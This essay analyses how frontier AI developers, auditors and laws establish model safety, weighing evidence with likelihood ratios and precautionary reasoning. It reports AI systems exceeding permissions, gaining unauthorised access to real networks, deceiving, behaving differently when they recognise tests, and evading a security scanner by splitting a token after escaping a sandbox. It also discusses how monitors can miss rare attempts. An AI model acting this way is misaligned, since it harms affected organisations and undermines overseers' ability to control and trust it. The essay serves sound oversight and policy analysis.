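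The **alignment tests** include an automated audit that tests the model in many simulated situations. Overall, the new model behaved slightly worse than Opus 5, an earlier Anthropic model, but better than Mythos 5. It was quicker than Opus 5 to believe people who said, without proof, that they had permission for something.

Monitoring continues after these tests. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably try to do harm more than once, so monitoring would catch it at least once. If monitors had an independent 30% chance of catching each attempt, they would catch at least one of ten attempts about 97% of the time. But a model that tried only once would go undetected 70% of the time, and ten attempts that exploited the same gap in monitoring might all go undetected. Anthropic tests whether its models can deliberately do something only very rarely, which suggests that it takes the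 possibility of rare attempts seriously.

When Anthropic's staff used the new model, monitors detected it working around safety filters and broken permission checks in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses. Anthropic thinks the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no aim of its own. It found no long-term deception, but the model was among the best it has tested at completing a secret side task without detection and at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Anthropic calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. This evidence deserves more weight, because the whole argument depends on models being bad at hiding things.

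Misuse requires a different argument, based on capability tests and safeguards. Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Safety from known weapons therefore depends on blocking such help. In the current version, described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, safeguards send many questions about biology and cybersecurity to a less capable model, and Anthropic keeps users' data for 30 days by default to look for abuse. A model's own refusals are less dependable. Levy and Perl cite research in which minor rewording made leading models switch between refusing and answering harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time.

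The last ingredient is **staff judgement**, because test scores alone don't determine whether a model is too dangerous. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then goes by "vibes", though he thinks it usually decides well. In one exercise with version 5.2, specialists worked on a problem involving viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 of 16 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its threshold for new weapons. Mowshowitz agrees, but wants to know what score would have changed the decision.

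He disagrees with Anthropic about a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, later estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. An estimate that close to the threshold can't settle whether it has been crossed. The developer's interest in the answer matters most when the evidence is uncertain and the developer makes the decision.

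### What only the developer can check

Anthropic ran most of the tests in the September card itself. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results for an earlier version, partly because those results depended on Anthropic's internal testing systems. Anyone who pays for access can try to trick Fable's safeguards. But outsiders can't repeat the monitoring of Anthropic's internal use, and they can't examine the training data or the model's internal activity unless Anthropic lets them.

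A safeguard that works in tests can also be switched off in practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure in the August report. Anthropic began using filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where contractors rated its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The disclosure counts in favour of Anthropic's candour, but it is also a reason to ask whether anyone has confirmed that a safeguard is running, as well as whether it works.

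Anthropic's search for its own security incidents gives an unusual chance to estimate d. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests, it reported three cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this scan missed some records. Staff noticed them in August while gathering material to share with METR, and found a fourth case. The first scan therefore found three of the four incidents now known.

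Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This resembles a test with planted faults, except that the searchers already knew what the faults looked like. Finding the four known incidents again is encouraging, but a search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four 5% of the time. Preparing for an outside review had exposed the gap before METR's staff read anything.

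### When the model recognises the test

Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise the test. Suppose a test, like the strict expert, passes 95% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. But if an unsafe model recognises the test 43% of the time and then behaves as well as a safe one, its chance of passing rises from 10% to about 47%, and the likelihood ratio of a pass falls from 9.5 to about 2. An official who was 80% confident that the model was safe would be about 89% confident after a pass, instead of 97%.

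More tests would help if the model's chance of recognising each one didn't depend on whether it recognised the others. Ten passes would then be over 1,000 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. But if there is a 43% chance that the model recognises every test and a 57% chance that it recognises none, that ratio can't rise above 2.3, however many tests it passes.

The 43% in this example comes from Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2, which *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines in detail. Investigators used tools that read some of the model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored each record of the automated audit from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of the records, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5,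 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

As cheema points out, Anthropic estimated neither how much recognising a test changed the model's behaviour nor in which direction, so these figures don't mean that the model was hiding bad behaviour in 43% of its tests. Researchers could estimate the effect by suppressing the internal activity that marks a situation as a test, then checking whether the model behaves worse. If it behaves the same either way, its recognition of tests doesn't weaken the evidence.

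A model that believes it is in a simulation can also look more dangerous than it is, because it may attack systems that it would otherwise leave alone. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the real internet. That explanation is only partly reassuring, because the systems Claude reached were real.

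The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar problem with Mythos 5. It had deliberately left internet access on and Anthropic's safeguards against cyberattacks off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better in follow-up tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the models behaved better because of better training or because they recognised the tests. The good results alone can't settle this, since either explanation would account for them.

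### Who else examines the claims

METR, an outside reviewer that has seen some of Anthropic's unpublished material, reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to enable a catastrophe through misaligned actions (METR, March 2026). METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and thought that several steps in the argument were weak without more analysis and experiments. Its confidence rested partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident, but a few weeks of use are weak evidence about rare failures.

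METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's argument did not adequately support its claim that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. The risk may still have been very low, but the review undercut Anthropic's argument for believing so. The review is also good evidence that METR is willing to disagree with a company whose cooperation it needs. However, it is partly up to a company whether to request such a review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's public mission, could have requested a review of the August report but had not done so when Mowshowitz discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

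AISI's tests of what models *can* do are less vulnerable to models recognizing that they are being tested, because a model can't fake breaking into a network. In December 2026 AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models took over Zero Energy, a simulated company network, without human help in every run that finished. AISI had hardened the network and had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

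AISI noted that it had turned the safeguards off, that nobody was defending the network, and that a mistake in the set-up had given the models extra access at the start. The result is therefore strong evidence of a dangerous ability and much weaker evidence about what a criminal could do to a defended company through OpenAI's public product. AISI said it supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity. It's useful to have a public body confirm a developer's warning, but OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra the month before, so customers could not have read this result before the release.

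In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (January 2026) proposed much more thorough outside examination of AI systems. They point out that these systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts. Most outside assessments rely on what the public can see, and a developer that gives an assessor more than that can influence the timing, the scope and what the assessor publishes.

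One proposal for auditing frontier AI companies defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which it describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly judge particular systems. Under the proposal, this level would be the minimum for frontier AI, and the leading companies should soon reach the next, where auditors see more unpublished material and examine the company as a whole. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to conduct audits at the top two levels.

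Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and the industry. Each audit would state the conditions under which it holds and would lapse when they change, which could happen within days for AI. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they stand to gain from more auditing. Their account of how little outsiders can currently establish is still persuasive, partly because it isn't flattering to their own work.

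Independent checks are also scarce in the research that developers draw on. Navaie's July 2026 pilot study of ten alignment papers found that none cited an independent check, with an interval of 0 to 28% for the share that do. The sample covered four areas, one of them with a single paper, and he is now working on a larger study with a second coder. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their own limitations seriously, so alignment researchers seem quite willing to say where they might be wrong.

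### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. Illinois's law also takes effect in 2027, and from 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

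The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign its safety chapter write a framework, send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model and, with some exceptions, bring in outside evaluators. The AI Office can investigate and fine them, but they don't need its approval to release a model. Levy and Perl cite a legal scholar's criticism that companies under the AI Act largely certify themselves.

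None of these rules requires anyone outside the company to accept that a model is safe before the company releases it. British offshore operators, by contrast, could not run a platform until the regulator had accepted their safety case. A framework describes how an AI company intends to assess and limit risk. The company has to publish one whether its next model is safe or dangerous, so the framework's existence is almost no evidence about that model's safety (a likelihood ratio of about 1). The framework becomes useful when someone can compare it with what the company did.

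Incident reports are better evidence, because a company with more failures has more to report, but they are written only after something has failed. Whistleblower protections could help earlier, because a lack of objections is stronger evidence of safety when staff can speak freely.

The Illinois audits could be a step towards independent acceptance, depending on what auditors are allowed to see and whether their objections have consequences. But a yearly audit is slow for this industry. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated ten weeks after the card for version 5.1, and Opus 5.5 came out in between.

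### Two events that bear on developers' judgement

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

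In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. This is evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release. A single refusal to release is nearly three times as likely from the strict developer described earlier as from the lenient one.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. OpenAI may have fixed the faults, but an unsafe model can also pass by chance if a developer tests enough versions. If each unsafe version had a 10% chance of wrongly passing, there would be about a 41% chance that at least one of five would pass. To judge which happened, an outsider would need to know how many versions OpenAI tried, and whether the final tests were new to the model and to the people who trained it.

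The other event was a public statement on 18 November that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, organised it. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the main charge is that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also criticised Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. They had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

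The signatories included both safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster. This variety makes their agreement more impressive by Tucker's test, because no single interest explains it. But it also makes it less clear whether they all meant the same thing, which is Miller's test. Someone who thinks Anthropic is reckless could sign the same sentence as someone who thinks its warnings are hypocritical. Nobody knows how many people read the sentence and declined to sign it.

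Anthropic has long argued that powerful AI is coming whether or not it takes part, and that it is better to have developers who worry about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. On this view, a pause by Anthropic alone would achieve little. The company can also point to its own disclosures, including the incidents and the higher risk rating. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company doesn't plan to release a stronger internal model, though it isn't slowing development broadly.

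These disclosures are good evidence that Anthropic sometimes reports information it would rather withhold. They aren't evidence against the charge about racing, since a company can be honest about a danger and still add to it. The statement is weak evidence about Fable 5.2 or any other model, because it concerns the company's strategy and its signatories did no testing for it.

### What an aircraft maker has to show

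Before a new airliner can carry passengers, its maker must satisfy a regulator on most of the safety questions that AI developers now decide for themselves.

| | New airliner | New frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Use covered | One type of aircraft, flown by trained crews within set limits | Almost anything users ask, apart from blocked subjects |
| Acceptable risk | Each catastrophic failure less than about once in a billion flight hours | Terms such as "low", which the developer chooses and applies |
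| Search for dangers | Analysis of each system and how it could fail | Tests for dangers that the developer and outside testers have thought of |
| Who tests | Mostly the maker, under the regulator's rules | Mostly the developer, by methods it largely chooses |
| Who accepts the result | The regulator, which delegates much of the work | The developer |
| After a design change | The maker shows the regulator that the changed aircraft complies | The developer tests the new model and publishes a new card |
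| After a serious failure | Official investigators publish their findings, and the regulator can ground the fleet | The developer investigates and, in some places, has to report it |

The table makes aviation look slightly better than it is, since the 737 MAX went through every stage in the middle column. Governments can also stop an AI model in an emergency. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both down for everyone to ensure it complied, as Simula notes. But that order came after release and relied on national security powers, not on a routine review of the safety argument.

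Aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours would make little sense for a chatbot, because most of a chatbot's failures are harmless and nobody knows how to count the rest. For this reason, Navaie treats the figure only as an analogy. Aviation's practice of finishing the safety review before the public uses the product would be easier to copy. An airline can't sell tickets for a new aircraft type while the regulator is still deciding whether the manufacturer's argument holds. By contrast, people had been using Opus 4.6 for months when METR found Anthropic's argument about automated research inadequate.

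## How much evidence is enough when a failure cannot be undone?

Whether it is reckless to let people use a product for months before anyone has checked the argument for its safety depends on what could go wrong in that time. Modest evidence is enough if the worst outcome is a fault that the developer can fix after a few complaints, but it may fall far short if the worst outcome is a disaster that nobody could reverse.

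### Why the stakes matter

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists can't avoid deciding how much evidence is enough. No evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so accepting one means judging the evidence strong enough, and that judgement depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone who checks a drug for a lethal ingredient should demand more certainty than someone who checks belt buckles for defects. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded before they set off the first bomb, and whether they had consciously asked the question. Compton's limit of three in a million, if he really used it, was such a threshold.

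Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis **inductive risk**. Some reply to Rudner that scientists should only report probabilities and leave the decision to others. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that this probability is right. That does not quite follow, since a scientist can offer a rough figure without treating it as settled.

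Heather Douglas argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists make many judgements about how much evidence is enough before they have any probability to report, and that officials never hear about them. In her main example, toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin for two years and published the results in 1978. Pathologists have counted the liver tumours on the slides from that study three times, with different results. For the 1990 count, which the paper industry requested, seven pathologists could not agree and decided by majority vote.

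A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will make dioxin look safer than it is, which may harm people's health, while one who calls them all cancerous may cost industry money for no reason. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 count. An official who sees only the final figure can't tell how the pathologists classified growths they were unsure about, so it is worth asking them.

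### Weighing the benefit against the loss

A simple rule connects the stakes to the evidence. If B is the benefit of releasing a technology, p the probability of a disaster and L the loss it would cause, release is worthwhile only if

B > p × L.

In other words, p has to be lower than B/L.

Suppose two new vaccines would each save 2,000 lives a year for ten years, and an official is 99.9% confident that each is harmless. The first is an ordinary injection. If it turned out to be harmful, doctors would notice and stop using it, but only after 200,000 people had died. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, the expected loss is 200 deaths. The vaccine would save 20,000 lives, so the official should approve it.

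The other vaccine is a live virus that spreads from person to person, so nobody could recall it. If it turned out to be harmful, it would kill 100 million people. At 99.9% confidence that it is safe, the expected loss is 100,000 deaths, five times the benefit. The official would need to be more than 99.98% confident, which means a chance of harm below 1 in 5,000. That small increase in confidence requires evidence five times as strong. Someone who starts out 80% confident needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 250 to reach 99.9%, and about 1,250 to reach 99.98%.

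Officials can also wait for more tests before deciding whether to release a technology. Suppose another year of tests would expose a harmful vaccine 90% of the time. For the injected vaccine, waiting would prevent 180 expected deaths but lose 2,000 lives the vaccine would have saved, so the official shouldn't wait. For the spreading vaccine, waiting would prevent 90,000 expected deaths, so the delay is justified. If the tests found nothing, the chance of harm would fall to about 1 in 10,000 and the expected loss to 10,000 deaths. The vaccine could still save 18,000 lives in the remaining nine years, so the official should then approve it.

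### Where the rule strains

An official needs a probability to use this rule, and for a new technology there may be no good estimate. The official can still calculate B/L and ask whether the evidence could show that p is lower. If the evidence for the spreading vaccine can't distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 50,000, it isn't enough, whichever figure is true.

Another difficulty is that some losses may have no limit. Human extinction would kill the roughly eight billion people now alive, but people who also count future generations put the loss far higher, and some would call it infinite. If L is infinite, the rule forbids any choice that has any chance of leading to extinction. That could include refusing a technology, since people might one day need it to prevent some other catastrophe. An official who treats the loss as infinite can only compare the chance of extinction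 with and without the release.

The rule also adds up gains and losses without considering who gets them. Suppose a company would earn $1 billion from a release, and a disaster would do $1 trillion of damage, but the company can't lose more than the $10 billion it owns. For the company, the release is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is below 1 in 10. For society as a whole, the chance must be below 1 in 1,000 if nobody else benefits.

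Even when the total benefit is large enough, people who gain nothing can object that nobody asked them. The MIRI essay, for example, accuses AI companies of gambling with humanity's survival without its knowledge or consent. Requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto over every new technology, so in practice a public authority has to consent on their behalf. This is a reason not to leave the decision to even a careful developer.

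### Who has to prove what?

The burden of proof determines what to do while nobody knows how likely the failure is. Under the precautionary principle, officials may act against a serious danger before they have proof that it is real. Some people who worry about AI want a stricter standard, often called affirmative safety, which requires a developer to show that the risk is acceptably low before going any further.

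MIRI's essay defends a version of this standard. It argues that if a company says it is building an AI far more intelligent than people, doesn't know how to control it and thinks it could cause human extinction, the company has to show that the AI won't. OpenAI hopes that AI will help solve the problem of aligning more powerful AI, but the essay argues that nobody knows whether an AI capable of solving this problem would arrive before one capable of causing a catastrophe.

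Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) defend the opposite view in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They founded the AI company Mechanize, so they have an interest in the answer. They complain that the book offers parables instead of evidence and a theory that nobody can test on today's AI. People made cars and planes safe by using them and correcting their faults, they argue, and developers have made language models much more controllable in the same way. They compare suspecting that friendly AI models are secretly hostile to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office is trying to poison everyone.

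A theory gains no support from observations if it fits every possible observation equally well. Yudkowsky and Soares can't treat a chatbot's bad behaviour as confirmation if they would also have explained away good behaviour. But this doesn't show that the danger is small. People trust a colleague's cookies because they have eaten many cookies without harm, but nobody has comparable experience with machines more capable than people. The lack of evidence for a catastrophe is reassuring only to the extent that such evidence would already have appeared if the danger were large.

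MIRI's position has the opposite weakness. If no experiment or argument could satisfy its standard, the standard amounts to a permanent ban. Its supporters should say what evidence would be enough.

Delay can also lead to deaths. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give resistance to driverless cars as an example of people blocking a technology that is safer than what it would replace. By Waymo's figures, its cars had about 840 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo had to drive those miles to get this evidence, so it could never have produced it if officials had demanded a record that long before allowing any driverless cars on the road. This argument works well for cars because one crash harms only a few people.

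OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes a similar case for iterative deployment, the practice of releasing gradually more capable models and learning from each. The company says that if progress is continuous, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If AI were to advance in a sudden leap, developers would need to be much more cautious with today's systems, which is why OpenAI at first withheld its early model GPT-2. OpenAI also admits that lessons from earlier models may not hold for later ones. Its case depends on how AI develops, so an official should also ask for evidence about that.

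The company has since moved towards the other side. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, should continue only with structured safety documentation. It describes full safety cases as a goal and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

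### Making the loss smaller

Kapoor and his co-authors think AI companies and their fiercest critics both focus too much on the technology itself. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but people and organisations to change more slowly, which would limit how fast AI transforms society. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so making individual models safe can't be the only defence. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected part of the response.

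In the rule, resilience reduces L instead of p. If better hospitals and faster treatments cut the spreading vaccine's possible death toll from 100 million to 10 million, the acceptable chance of harm would rise from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 500. An official may find it easier to improve hospitals than to find evidence ten times as strong. Better hospitals would also help against dangers nobody has thought of. But resilience doesn't help with a loss from which nobody can recover, which is what many of the critics worry about.

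Two of these researchers set out an earlier version of this view in 2025. oliviahelens summarizes that version in *AI is Not Normal Technology* and reports their warning that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. That risk is real and should be weighed alongside the other harms of delay.

### False alarms

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner tested the common claim that precaution leads to much needless regulation. They collected 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms. In about a third, the danger was real. In another third, scientists still didn't know whether it was. In most of the rest, regulators had never acted, critics had looked at only one of several dangers, or the issue was a choice between two risks.

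Only four were genuine false alarms. In those cases, the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, was slow to allow irradiated food, planted extra corn to offset a blight that did less damage than expected, and vaccinated people against a swine flu epidemic that never came.

Hansen and Tickner's figures give only limited support to their conclusion that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that there was no danger. If half of the undecided cases also turn out to be harmless, the total could rise from four to nearly twenty. The list also came from critics' examples rather than a random sample of regulations, so it can't show how often precaution is a mistake.

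The swine flu programme shows that precautions can be dangerous too. In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a new flu strain that resembled the deadly one of 1918. President Ford's experts unanimously supported vaccinating the whole country. A member of an advisory committee had suggested stockpiling the vaccine until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but the minutes record no real discussion of this. About 40 million people received the vaccine. The government stopped the programme after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that was at least five times as common in vaccinated people as in others. By mid-December there had been 107 reported cases and six deaths.

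This doesn't prove the decision was wrong at the time. The 1957 flu killed about 70,000 Americans, so even a 1% chance of a similar epidemic meant about 700 expected deaths. But vaccinating a whole country also carries risks, and many of the experts thought there was little to lose. They should have examined the case for acting as carefully as the case for waiting.

Nuclear power is a harder case. One critic argued that fear of accidents stopped the United States from building reactors and left it dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner reply that the main reasons were economic, and that reactor orders had fallen sharply before Three Mile Island. They are probably right about much of the decline. But where fear did lead someone to build a coal plant instead of a reactor, it probably led to more deaths. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year. At the death rates given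 earlier, generating that much electricity from coal would kill about 200 people a year.

### Late warnings

Asbestos is a standard example of the opposite mistake. A British factory inspector warned about the harm from its dust in 1898, but Britain didn't ban the last type still in use until 1999. The diseases can take decades to appear, so a company's workers could stay healthy for years while inhaling a fatal dose. If use of such a material doubles every ten years and the disease takes thirty years to develop, eight times as many people will be using it when the first users fall ill.

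A European Environment Agency report quoted by The Nature Institute says weak standards of risk assessment hid the harm from asbestos, benzene and mad cow disease. But the agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making* repeats an earlier finding that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more in such cases than a lack of trusted information. Asking for more proof would have done little to help where officials already had good evidence and failed to act on it.

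The agency's first collection of case histories contained only late warnings. Its editors had invited industry to send examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable. The collection therefore shows how reassurance can last too long, but not how often warnings turn out to be right. Together with the false alarms, these cases suggest that officials should demand evidence earlier when a harm takes a long time to appear or a product would be hard to withdraw.

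### When can people learn from failure?

Correcting a technology's faults as they appear in use works only if people can see the failures. An airliner crash is obvious, but asbestos harmed people long before they had symptoms. Enough people and institutions must also survive a failure to fix its cause. And early failures must resemble later ones, because correcting a fault in a weak system may not prevent a fault that appears only in a stronger one.

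A recent episode at OpenAI met all of these conditions reasonably well. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods. It often kept trying when it ran into the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment it worked in, whereas earlier models had given up. During one test it spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then posted its results on a public website, although it had been instructed to post them only on OpenAI's internal chat system. In another case, a security scanner stopped it from using a password-like token, so it split the token in two and put the pieces back together later.

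OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour. Only a limited group inside the company was using the model, under close monitoring, so staff could pause access, write new tests based on the incident, retrain the model and add a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions. They then restored limited access, and several weeks later OpenAI reported no further serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

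This is good evidence for iterative deployment, since no test written beforehand had revealed the problem. It also shows why the record of earlier models can mislead. They had stayed inside their sandboxes because they lacked the persistence to get out, so their good behaviour was almost no evidence of how a more persistent model would behave. The company was also fortunate that the failure was easy to see, because the model described its plan to get around the scanner both to the user and in its written reasoning.

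Even this small failure was partly irreversible. OpenAI quickly withdrew what the model had posted, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. The method was just a faster way to train a small language model, which was harmless. If it had been a recipe for a weapon, withdrawing it would not have stopped people who had already seen it from using it.

### Introducing a technology in stages

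Engineers often choose something between banning a technology and releasing it to everyone. When nobody can show that a system meets a very strict safety target, Littlewood and Strigini suggest that officials could refuse it, allow it while admitting that their confidence is limited, or set a less strict target for its early years. Setting a less strict target is openly a political decision about acceptable risk, and it doesn't require anyone to overstate the technical evidence.

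Limited early use also produces better evidence for the next decision. By the rule of three, a developer with n uses and no failures could expect up to about three failures in the next n uses. If it instead expanded tenfold, to 10n uses in total, it could expect up to about 27. These numbers are the same whatever the size of n. Growing in small steps therefore limits how many failures can happen before someone can stop, as long as the new uses resemble the old ones.

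OpenAI lists several ways to limit early use of a risky model. It could keep the model in a controlled setting, give access only to trusted users, or release something the AI has developed instead of the AI itself. For example, a company might keep its model private and sell a drug the model designed, which would go through ordinary medical trials. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is more like releasing the spreading vaccine, because nobody can recall every copy.

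Developers should also write down in advance what would make them stop. NASA changed its definition of an engine failure after it found cracks, and a developer with customers waiting will feel similar pressure to change its criteria. A useful stopping rule specifies something observable, such as one confirmed escape from a sandbox, and gives someone the authority to act on it without the sales department's approval. The people who monitor the system must also be quick enough to stop it before it does serious harm.

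Even an accident that everyone considers improbable needs a plan. Nuclear regulators whose models of fallout stopped at 50 miles had little to offer anyone farther away. The case for resilience is strongest in this kind of planning. Storing the swine flu vaccine in 1976 would have been such a plan, but some officials feared that the vaccine would reach people too late, as it had in 1957, when people had received only about a quarter of the doses by the time the epidemic arrived.

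### If the first serious failure is the last

Expanding the use of a technology gradually protects people only if smaller failures come before the one that nobody can survive. If doubling the use of a system could bring three failures, and one of them would destroy a civilisation, gradual expansion offers no protection. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that AI poses this problem. They argue that engineers can test and correct an AI before it is able to defeat humanity, but that afterwards their methods have to work the first time.

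Barnett and colleagues reply that there is unlikely to be a sharp line between the time before AI systems can resist human control and the time after. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to simply switch off, yet it can't take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar middle stage, when systems can resist control in some circumstances but not others. This would give people time to notice and fix problems.

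This is a good argument against assuming a sudden leap, but gradual progress alone isn't enough to establish safety. An AI that had dangerous aims and knew it would lose a fight with its developers might behave well at every intermediate stage, so its good behaviour would have a likelihood ratio of about 1. Nobody has shown that such an AI exists, and the episode at OpenAI is some evidence that failures appear early, since that model broke rules before it was powerful. However, it broke them to finish an assigned task, so the episode isn't evidence of how a model with a reason to wait would behave.

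Correcting failures also takes time. If new models arrive every few weeks and it takes months to understand a failure, developers may have moved on before they can use what they have learned. Kapoor and his co-authors expect slow institutions to delay AI's effects on society, which would allow more time for correction, but those same slow institutions would have to do much of the correcting.

An official who can't rule out an irreversible failure could set a limit on capability and require a separate argument for going beyond it. That argument would need evidence other than the good behaviour of weaker systems, much as the physicists at CERN relied on evidence from cosmic rays and dense stars when they could not learn by trial and error. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, supports limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to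 people, but insists that developers keep building smarter AI for benefits such as new treatments for disease. Such a limit would be useful only if developers set it well below the dangerous level, because nobody knows exactly where that level is.
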